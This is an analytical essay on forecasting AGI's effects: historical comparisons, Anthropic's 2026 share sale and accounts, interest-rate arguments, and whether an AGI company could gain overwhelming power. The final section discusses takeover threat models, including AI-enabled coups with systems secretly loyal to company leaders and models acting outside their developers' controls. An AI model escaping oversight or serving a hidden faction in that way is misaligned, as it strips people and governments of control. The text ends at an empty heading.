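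An AGI developer that followed the East India Company's path would gain some of the powers of a state and later lose them to a government. The company kept its powers for so long partly because letters between London and Calcutta took months, so ministers learned what it had done long afterwards. Governments can watch a data centre on their own soil much more closely. But an AGI might help its owner outwit officials, and the company had nothing like that.

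A government might take control of AGI from the start, as the US government did with nuclear weapons. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the government's main plutonium plant during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A 1946 law then made the government the sole owner of the material needed for a bomb. If AGI were treated the same way, its developer could change the balance of power between countries and earn almost nothing. The UN's secretary-general has already proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an AI version of the US nuclear regulator, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

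Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that an atomic explosion is unmistakable and had immediate effects, whereas AGI has no clear threshold and its economic effects would take decades. In May 2026 they added that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The main methods for building AI are widely known. AI does need advanced chips, and the US restricts their export, but anyone can copy an open-weight model that someone else has trained.

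AGI may also be less decisive in war than the atomic bomb was. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

These are good reasons to doubt that a government could keep AGI to itself for long, but a government might still try. Another concern, raised in the newsletter Interconnects, is that public hostility could hold AI back much as it did civilian nuclear power. US regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. The comparison may be limited, because a country could replace nuclear power with coal and gas but might have no substitute for AGI if its rivals were using it.

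### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for comparing AI with ordinary technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to have large effects, but over decades. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divided this process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and firms, professions and laws reorganise around them. AI laboratories can speed up the first stage, but the last depends on everyone else and can be slow, as it was when factories took 40 years to reorganise around electric motors.

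This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor should a breakthrough make anyone more sceptical of it. Narayanan's evidence concerns what happens outside the laboratory. Writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, so agents that write it leave most of the job still to be done. His team also found that AI agents' reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recognise their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically.

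He also uses the example of cash machines, which took over part of the teller's job and made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew. But US teller jobs have declined since about 2010, as customers have moved to banking on their phones and no longer need branches as much. An economist who studied teller jobs only up to 2005 would have missed this decline.

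The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. A chatbot can fit into existing work as a human assistant does, so nobody needs to rebuild a factory first. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The 76% figure counts doctors who had used the tool, which is much weaker evidence of change than relying on it. But the survey Narayanan and Kapoor prefer dates from 2024, before capable agents existed.

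The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that AI laboratories could transform their own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms. It expects this to produce systems able to overcome many of the obstacles in other industries. New companies could also avoid the delay because they have no old habits to change. An industry could then reorganise as fast as these companies can take customers from established ones, though this would still be slow where newcomers need licences or years of medical trials.

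Other critics reject the inference that if AI's effects are slow, they will also be ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike any past technology. This is right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from current data. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are adopting generative AI in an ordinary way, but both sides could have expected that of current systems. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can. That leaves out speed. Someone could believe that AI will replace all human work and still expect it to take 60 years, which would matter a great deal to anyone starting a career now.

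The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay in 2026 and accepted its argument about jobs, but not its view of the dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with him about the dangers, since a criminal who uses AI to attack a company doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change. They rely on better defences to limit such attacks. Electricity can therefore be a good guide to how fast AI changes accounting, but not to how fast it changes crime.

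Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. He doubts that even this would quickly put everyone out of work, because trials, laws and organisations would still slow adoption. But we can't judge from past technologies how likely such a discontinuity is, since none of them could do research on their own successors.

### When to abandon a reference class

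Investors in failed railways and internet companies also believed that their case was special. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) therefore asks for strong arguments from people who expect AI to transform society. But a rule of never accepting exceptions would have failed at least once. A forecaster in 1750 who relied on thousands of years of economic history would have predicted almost no lasting growth in income per person, and the industrial revolution would have proved the forecast wrong.

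Special pleading means asking for an exception without giving a reason that one would accept in other cases. "AI is far more powerful than electricity" is special pleading, because people could have said the same of electricity and steam. To make a better argument, someone must identify what caused the earlier results, show that this cause is missing, and predict something that the earlier cases would not lead us to expect. One such argument is that past automation left new tasks to people only because machines couldn't do them, so we should expect firms with AGI to give most new intellectual tasks to AI. Someone who says that AI will spread as slowly as electricity must likewise show that the causes of the earlier delay are still present.

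Some proposed tests of whether AI is on an ordinary path are too weak. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests that it is, as long as simple trends predict AI's performance and computing power, energy and data limit it. But a steady doubling every few months is a simple trend, and it could transform the economy within a decade. Even the AI Futures Project expects a smooth but very steep curve. Chips and energy would also limit an economy growing at 30% a year.

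Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more useful test by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI outperformed them at both, the claim that human limits matter in few real tasks would look wrong, though their argument about slow adoption could survive.

Evidence against one comparison need not count against the others. If accounting firms built around AI won most of their market within five years, electricity would no longer be a reasonable guide to the speed of change, but it might still be the best guide to profits if regulators then capped the developer's prices. Comparisons with Google would lose most of their value if a government began deciding who could buy the best models, even if those models spread slowly. If a developer's lead kept growing for several years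 after AI took over its research, none of these historical cases would be a good guide to its profits, because none involved a product that could take over its developer's research.

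## What share prices and interest rates predict

Investors who find no good historical guide to AGI must still decide what to pay for shares in companies that are trying to build it. The share price is a kind of forecast, and unlike people answering a survey, investors lose money if they are wrong. Anthropic's shares have had a public price since November 2026. Long-term interest rates are another such forecast, of the growth of whole economies rather than one company's profits.

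### The sale of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought $93.5 billion of its shares at $83 each. It was the largest initial public offering, or first sale of shares to the public, on record. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Their purchases are weaker evidence of what the shares are worth, because all seven make chips or rent out computing power and gain when AI developers spend more.

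Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and closed that day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next week they fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). The latest closing price was $119.68 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*).

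Reports of Anthropic's total value differ partly because people count its shares differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found about 13.1 billion shares in the prospectus, before Anthropic enlarged the sale, and another 2.8 billion that staff may receive later. With roughly 13.5 billion shares after the sale, the company was worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price, $1.0 trillion at the share price's low and $1.6 trillion in early December. Including the shares staff may receive raises the December figure to nearly $2 trillion.

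A small change in expected growth could explain a rise of about 60% in the company's share price within two weeks. Revenue that grows by 24% a year for ten years ends up 64% higher than revenue that grows by 18%. If investors can't tell which of those rates is more likely, the price can swing this much on little news. The public offering also covered only about 8% of the shares, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set a price for the whole company.

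### What the accounts show

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table uses figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter totals.

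| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $0.2 billion | | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but growth had slowed sharply. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, up from $47 billion in May. Revenue for the whole third quarter was equivalent to only $67.8 billion a year. If both figures count sales in the same way, growth must have been much slower in August and September than in early summer.

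In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran attributes the slowdown to OpenAI's gains, a shortage of computing power and customers who moved to cheaper open models. He also notes that five customers provide a quarter of revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a temporary period when Anthropic's models were weaker than its rivals', and he thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, because a lack of computing power or a weak model can be fixed within months, while a lasting move to open models would limit growth for years.

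Whether Anthropic even makes money depends on the measure. In the first half of 2026 it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Damodaran puts the loss at over $8 billion after removing the largest accounting charge. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

The charge came from loans that lenders could exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and the shares it has promised become worth $3 billion, it records a loss of $2 billion, although no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that these charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year. Much of the loss therefore arose because investors thought the company was becoming more valuable.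 The operating result is a better guide to the business, but it includes other unusual items, such as a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for matching staff donations. Without that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### Buying computing power years in advance

A developer has to forecast its own sales when it orders computing power. Anthropic evidently ordered too little for 2026. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and gave this as the main reason for its operating loss.

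Anthropic has since committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and the buildings and equipment for it. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not customers use it, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were contractually bound to buy only about $10.8 billion of services, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

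The commitments look less extreme when spread over time. Rijo reports that they run for about two decades, which works out at an average of $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's present revenue. But $70 billion falls due within the first 12 months. Damodaran calculates that computing costs had fallen to 48% of revenue by the latest quarter in the original prospectus. If they stayed at that level, $70 billion of computing would go with revenue of about $146 billion:

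$70 billion ÷ 0.48 ≈ $146 billion

That is more than twice the third quarter's yearly rate. The figure is only a rough guide to what Anthropic expects, since payments don't always fall in the year when a company uses the capacity. A company can also survive a forecast that proves too high if it has enough cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale brought in almost $118 billion more. That would pay for several disappointing years, but not for two decades of them.

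### Why a $30 trillion market is not a forecast

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors it had a total addressable market of more than $30 trillion. A *total addressable market* is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. For comparison, 191 listed US technology companies had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*).

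Anthropic used a larger number in the prospectus itself. Cape Fear Advisors found only one market-size figure in the document: more than $40 trillion, which is what the world's knowledge workers earned in 2025. Anthropic described this as the economic value of their work and did not claim that it would collect the money.

Other companies have published enormous estimates of their markets before selling shares. SpaceX claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in 2026. Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by including travel in people's own cars and on public transport. In 2024 Uber's customers spent about $163 billion, less than 3% of that estimate, and Uber kept $44 billion of that spending as revenue. Uber has become a successful company anyway, so an inflated market estimate doesn't show that a business is bad, but it is little help in valuing one.

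To get from wages to revenue, an investor must estimate how much of the work AI will do, what it will cost compared with a worker, and how much of the business Anthropic will win. Starting from $40 trillion, three sets of guesses give:

| Proportion of the work AI does | AI's price compared with wages | Anthropic's part of sales | Anthropic's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | $10 billion |
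| 25% | 10% | 20% | $200 billion |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | $1.6 trillion |

The lowest result is less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone. The middle one matches the sales that Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade. All three are consistent with the same $40 trillion market, so knowing the market's size barely narrows the forecast.

The market could also be larger than this figure, because firms would use cheap AI for work that they pay nobody to do today, and AI could move into physical work, which knowledge workers' wages don't include. But if AI did all of today's office work at a tenth of the cost and firms wanted no more of it, the market would be $4 trillion. Current wages reflect the price of work before AI changes it, and that change is one of the main things an investor needs to predict.

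### What a buyer must believe

Damodaran distinguishes between *valuing* a company, by estimating the cash it will produce, and *pricing* it, by working out what other buyers will pay. He expected investors to price Anthropic using measures such as its latest month of sales multiplied by 12. A price set this way is as much a forecast of other investors' opinions as of the company's profits.

Even so, one can work backwards from a price to the revenue that would justify it. Cape Fear Advisors did this before the sale, when press reports suggested that Anthropic might seek a value of $2 trillion. They calculated that next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, or $193 billion at the slowest of the eight growth rates they measured from Anthropic's history. In both cases they assumed revenue would then grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade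 from a similar size, roughly 18% a year. They also assumed investors would value each dollar of Anthropic's revenue as they now value Meta's, at $6.66, or Alphabet's, at $8.36.

The lower starting point leads to revenue of about $372 billion after ten years. At Alphabet's multiple, the company would then be worth $3.1 trillion:

$372 billion × 8.36 ≈ $3.1 trillion ≈ $2 trillion × 1.045¹⁰

A buyer at $2 trillion would therefore earn 4.5% a year, or 2.2% at Meta's multiple. US government bonds paid about 5% at the time with far less risk. The higher starting point leads to revenue of about $880 billion and a return of 11.4% to 13.9%. The same calculation works for the prices at which the shares have since traded:

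| Value of the company at purchase | Yearly return if next year's revenue is $82 billion | If it is $193 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 trillion (offer price) | 8.5–11% | 18–21% |
| $1.6 trillion (early December) | 4.5–7% | 14–16.5% |
| $2.0 trillion | 2.2–4.5% | 11.4–13.9% |

Issuing shares to staff might reduce buyers' annual returns in the first two rows by up to two percentage points. The offer price still looks reasonable in both cases, but the early-December price is a poor deal if the slowdown continues.

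Someone who paid the early-December price and wanted to earn 10% a year would need Anthropic to be worth about $4.2 trillion in ten years. If its ratio of market value to revenue were then halfway between Meta's and Alphabet's, it would need annual revenue of about $550 billion. Amazon's revenue was $638 billion in 2024, so buyers are betting that Anthropic will become another giant company. They don't need to expect AGI to transform the world economy, since $550 billion is less than 0.5% of world output today.

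But the price doesn't show that they rule out such a transformation. A price is an average over everything that might happen, and very different beliefs can produce the same one. Suppose investors see a 3% chance that Anthropic will prove to be worth $40 trillion and a 97% chance that it will prove to be worth $0.41 trillion:

0.03 × $40 trillion + 0.97 × $0.41 trillion ≈ $1.6 trillion

An investor who was certain of $1.6 trillion would pay the same. Share prices also leave out futures in which shareholders don't get paid. An investor who expects governments to seize AGI, or expects AGI to kill everyone, has no reason to pay more for Anthropic shares, however powerful they expect its systems to become.

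Cape Fear Advisors' method also depends heavily on history. Models released in the six months to September provided over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a ten-year forecast has to cover products that nobody has designed yet. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning that it may "imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. If the plan succeeds, Alphabet's best decade may be a poor guide to Anthropic's growth, which could be faster, or slower if rivals use the same method.

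Investors have paid for future growth before. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that 71–77% of a $2 trillion price for Anthropic would have been for growth not yet in its revenue. For Facebook in 2012 the figure was 56–65%, and for Google in 2004 it was at most 19%. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value within four months, but buyers who held on to them did very well.

The dot-com boom is a less comforting comparison. In October 1999, 199 internet companies were together worth about 21 times their sales. In early December 2026, Anthropic was worth about 24 times its annualized third-quarter sales. Such a high multiple depends heavily on growth continuing, but it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is overpriced. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, while the internet companies as a group had modest sales and heavy losses.

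### How revenue forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have mostly been too low. In September 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. In February 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic expected $2.2 billion that year, or $3.7 billion if things went very well. In 2026 Anthropic gave investors a forecast for its second quarter, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

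| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $2.2–3.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $11.6 billion | about $13 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit, same quarter | $559 million | $974 million |

The longer-range forecast was the least accurate. In early 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic projection for its 2027 revenue was $34.5 billion, but it brought in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The outside forecasters in Epoch AI's survey also greatly underestimated revenue for 2025.

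Companies have reasons to give investors targets they can beat, especially just before selling shares. Anthropic's second-quarter forecast was also easier to make because part of the quarter had already passed. Even so, profit came out 74% above the forecast. Profit was much harder to predict than revenue because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Anthropic correctly warned that later quarters might not be profitable, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported.

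This record makes a rule such as "AI companies always exaggerate their sales" hard to defend, but it doesn't justify raising every new forecast either. OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they grew faster than expected, and a full list of AI companies that made forecasts in 2024 would include many that missed them. Anthropic's third quarter had already disappointed investors at an October meeting. A company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can't grow twelvefold each year for long, because three more such years would bring its annual revenue to about the size of today's world economy.

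### Why interest rates should rise before AGI

A share price reflects one company's position as well as AI's overall effect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for a price that depends only on the overall effect. In a 2023 essay, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argued that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction.

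Consider someone who earns $50,000 and expects to earn $100,000 in ten years. An extra dollar will matter less to her once she is richer. If it will matter half as much, she won't lend a dollar now unless she gets at least two back, which requires interest of about 7% a year. If everyone expects to become richer this quickly, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to save. Economists write this as:

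real interest rate = impatience + coefficient × growth of consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later simply because it is sooner. The coefficient measures how quickly the value people get from an extra dollar falls as they grow richer. With impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With a coefficient of 1.5, the rates are 4% and 46%.

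Expected extinction also raises interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. If everyone faced a 5% chance of dying each year from an AI catastrophe, lenders would want about five percentage points more interest. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved less when they thought nuclear war was more likely.

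With this argument, a forecaster can use interest rates without deciding whether AGI will go well. In early 2023 long-term real rates were below 2%, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors were not expecting AGI with either kind of effect in the next 30 years. Anyone who was sure that investors were wrong could profit by betting on higher rates, and the bet would pay off once other investors changed their minds, even if AGI had not yet arrived.

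However, a low rate is much better evidence against a high probability of AGI than against a modest one. Suppose a 30-year bond would normally pay a real rate of 3%, so that a dollar repaid in 30 years is worth 41 cents today. If there is a 10% chance that by then people will be either dead or so rich that the dollar is worth nothing to them, its value today falls by 10%, to 37 cents. The bond's real yearly return then rises only to 3.4%.

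| Chance that the repayment will be worthless | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.2% |

A change of 0.4 points is common in the bond market and could easily have other causes, so nobody could tell from interest rates alone whether investors agreed with the economists who gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

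The argument assumes that the people who lend money expect to become richer themselves. AGI could raise average income while leaving many people poorer, and fear of poverty makes people save. Suppose a worker sees a 50% chance that AGI will triple her income and a 50% chance that it will halve it. Her expected income rises by 75%. But with a coefficient of 1, an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to her in the good case and twice as much in the bad one:

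0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 1.17

On average, a future dollar is worth more to her than a present one, so if she were not impatient she would lend a dollar even if she got only 86 cents back. If enough savers were in her position, the prospect of AGI would lower interest rates. This is a serious problem for the argument because forecasts of wages differ so widely. It applies less to the rich investors who own most financial assets and would probably gain from AGI.

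The size of the coefficient relating expected growth to real interest rates is also uncertain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth, which earlier studies had often failed to show. But their data included no country where people expected growth of 30% a year. Estimating interest rates at that level of growth means extrapolating beyond the data, as does using past automation to predict an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

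Another objection is that investors may not have thought about AGI. US share prices hit a record high on 19 February 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency, and then fell by a third in about a month. The information was public, but most investors hadn't acted on it. The few investors who take explosive growth seriously may not have enough money to move the bond market, which includes tens of trillions of dollars in US government debt alone. Many of the largest bondholders, such as central banks and pension funds, buy bonds for policy or legal reasons, not because of their views on growth.

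This last objection has become weaker since 2023. Investors now study AI closely, and buyers of Anthropic's shares could read about catastrophic risk and faster AI research in its prospectus. In late 2026, large investors are less likely to have overlooked the possibility, though they may have considered it without taking it literally, as Cunningham admitted doing in his own work.

### What bond markets have done

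In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured interest rates on US bonds around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, long-term rates should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. The changes were largest for bonds with many years to run and appeared in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds.

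In the standard model, a fall in yields like this means that investors lowered their forecasts of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign that a change in ordinary uncertainty about growth explained it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, which makes it unlikely that investors were just expecting AI to reduce inflation.

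But a release changes prices only if it differs from what investors already expected. If they expected a huge advance and got a large one, rates could fall even though AI had improved a lot. Those two years had few major releases, and expectations about the US central bank were moving bond prices throughout. The study is good evidence that new models did not raise investors' expectations of explosive growth at that time, but it can't show how investors would react to the much more capable systems of 2026.

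By late October 2026, US government bonds paid about 5% a year before inflation, the figure Cape Fear Advisors used for comparison. Prices had recently been rising by 3.7% a year. The real rate is about 1.3% if investors expect that to continue, or about 3% if they expect inflation to return to the central bank's 2% target. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid more than 4% above inflation in early 2000, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI.

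Suppose the real rate on a ten-year bond is 3% and would be 2% without AGI. A 9% chance that AGI will make the repayment worthless to lenders within ten years could account for the whole difference. Higher government borrowing or the race to build data centres could also explain it. If lenders thought the chance was 50%, the rate would be about 9%. An economic boom that began only a few years before repayment would raise the rate less, because lenders would not yet be rich enough to disregard the repayment. Even so, a real rate of 1% to 3% would be hard to explain if many wealthy investors believed that explosive growth or extinction would probably arrive by the early 2030s.

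## How much power an AGI company could gain

Share prices and interest rates are forecasts of profit and growth, not of power. Anthropic legally separates control from profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust can appoint most of the board. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. Investors who bought ordinary shares in November got a claim on profits but little say in how the company uses its technology.

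### Wealth, market power, influence and force

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A company can do this by paying people (wealth), by setting terms that customers can't refuse (market power), by shaping what governments do (political influence), or by physically compelling people (force).

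A company can have one kind of power without the others. Saudi Aramco is among the most profitable companies in the world, but the Saudi state owns nearly all of it and decides how much oil it pumps. A town's only water company has customers who can't switch to another supplier, but a regulator may keep its profits low. A newspaper that loses money every year can force a minister to resign. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had tens of thousands of fighters in June 2023, when it sent a column towards Moscow. Its founder died two months later, and the Russian state took over much of what he had built.

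An AGI developer could try to use one kind of power to gain another, for example by spending its profits on lobbying, but each attempt could fail.

### The argument for extreme power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the most extreme possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources that is, in his words, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The argument that an AGI company could get one has four premises:

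1. One developer gets well ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead lasts, or grows, for long enough to be useful.
3. Its system gives it overwhelming advantages in strategy, research or weapons.
4. No government or rival stops it in time.

No developer was well ahead in late 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were nearly equal, and the best open-weight models were only months behind. A large lead would probably require AI that does nearly all AI research, which no company has yet.

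A company that got ahead might be able to stay ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that it could buy most of the world's AI chips, because its better methods would let it earn more from each one. It could also lobby for rules that favour it, or sabotage its rivals. But *Mythos and AI enabled coups* points to a history of "rapid diffusion", in which other laboratories and eventually open models catch up with each advance. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects this to change once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets well enough to leak them. That would make spying harder, but rivals could still discover the same methods themselves or learn from any product the leader sold.

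The premise about overwhelming advantages has the least evidence. Even a brilliant strategist needs forces to command, and new weapons need factories. James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI would face the threat of nuclear retaliation. But a company might not need its own army if it could gain control of a state that has one.

Seizing a state has so far required the cooperation of many people. The Soviet officials who tried to take power in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, or an AI company's leaders could build systems that secretly serve them. The argument is serious because it explains which historical safeguard would disappear, but it depends on governments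 giving AI systems real authority over weapons and administration without checking whom the systems obey, which governments can still decide not to do.

The argument also assumes that the company controls the system. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour could lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If that happened with a system powerful enough to dominate the world, the company would not hold that power.

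Putting a probability on the whole argument is difficult because its premises tend to be true together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research becomes extremely fast, and that each of the four premises would then have a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it. Otherwise each has a 20% chance. The overall probability is:

0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 2.5%

Someone who averaged the two cases first would give each premise a 25% chance and get 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4%, less than a sixth of the correct answer. These numbers are invented, but the same mistake is easy to make with real estimates. An outcome that depends on many doubtful premises is more likely than it looks if one development would make all of them more probable.

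### Outgrowing everyone else

A company could in principle come to dominate without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster than the rest of the world. Suppose it starts with 1% of world income and doubles every year, while everyone else's income grows by 3%. It overtakes them after *t* years, where:

1 × 2^t = 99 × 1.03^t, so t = ln 99 ÷ ln (2 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 6.9

| Year | Company's income | Everyone else's income | Company's share |
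|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% |

The company's starting size matters much less than the growth rates. Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about 0.06% of world output. A company whose income began at that level would need about 11 years instead of seven. At the original starting size, a company that grew by 30% a year would need about 20 years. If it doubled every year but its customers and suppliers used its products to grow by 50% a year, it would need 16. If they also doubled every year, it would never overtake them.

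A small company can double its revenue in a year by winning customers from others or getting existing customers to spend more. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew twelvefold in a year. But by year seven in the table, the AGI company's income exceeds everyone else's combined, so its customers couldn't provide that income even if they spent all their money on its products. Most of its output would have to be for its own use, such as robots that build more robots.

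The calculation also leaves out what the company must buy. Suppose that for each dollar of income it needs 50 cents' worth of chips, electricity, minerals and other goods from outsiders. It would then need 27% of everything outsiders produce in year six, 53% in year seven and slightly more than 100% in year eight. Its suppliers would raise their prices long before then and invest the extra money in growing faster than 3%. The company can avoid this only by making nearly all its own inputs, which means owning mines, power stations and chip factories as well as the best AI.

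For this to happen, according to Forethought, the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then need to acquire more than half of the world's buildings, machines and other physical capital before it lost that monopoly. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and could double it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimated that physical capital would at first double only about once a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. No AI developer has recently kept a lead for even one year. Forethought called the outcome plausible but unlikely. A later note to the essay puts the chances somewhat higher, because the company might by then have AI far more capable than the first AGI.

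A country has a better chance than a company of outgrowing the rest of the world. In Forethought's simple model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because greater output allows for more AI workers, which raise output further. If one economy has 60% of world output and at first grows at 6% a year, while the other has 40% and at first grows at 4%, the larger one has 69% after ten years and 86% after 15. A country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the others this way if they trade with one another, since together they would form the larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but it and its allies together have more than half.

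Copying might prevent the leading country from outgrowing the rest of the world. Forethought expects that AI systems built in the US would instruct workers in, say, Germany on how to make robots in existing German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. German firms could then study the new robots. The US government could ban such deals, but its companies would lose very profitable sales. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a determined effort to prevent copying, but is unsure whether any country would.

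### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

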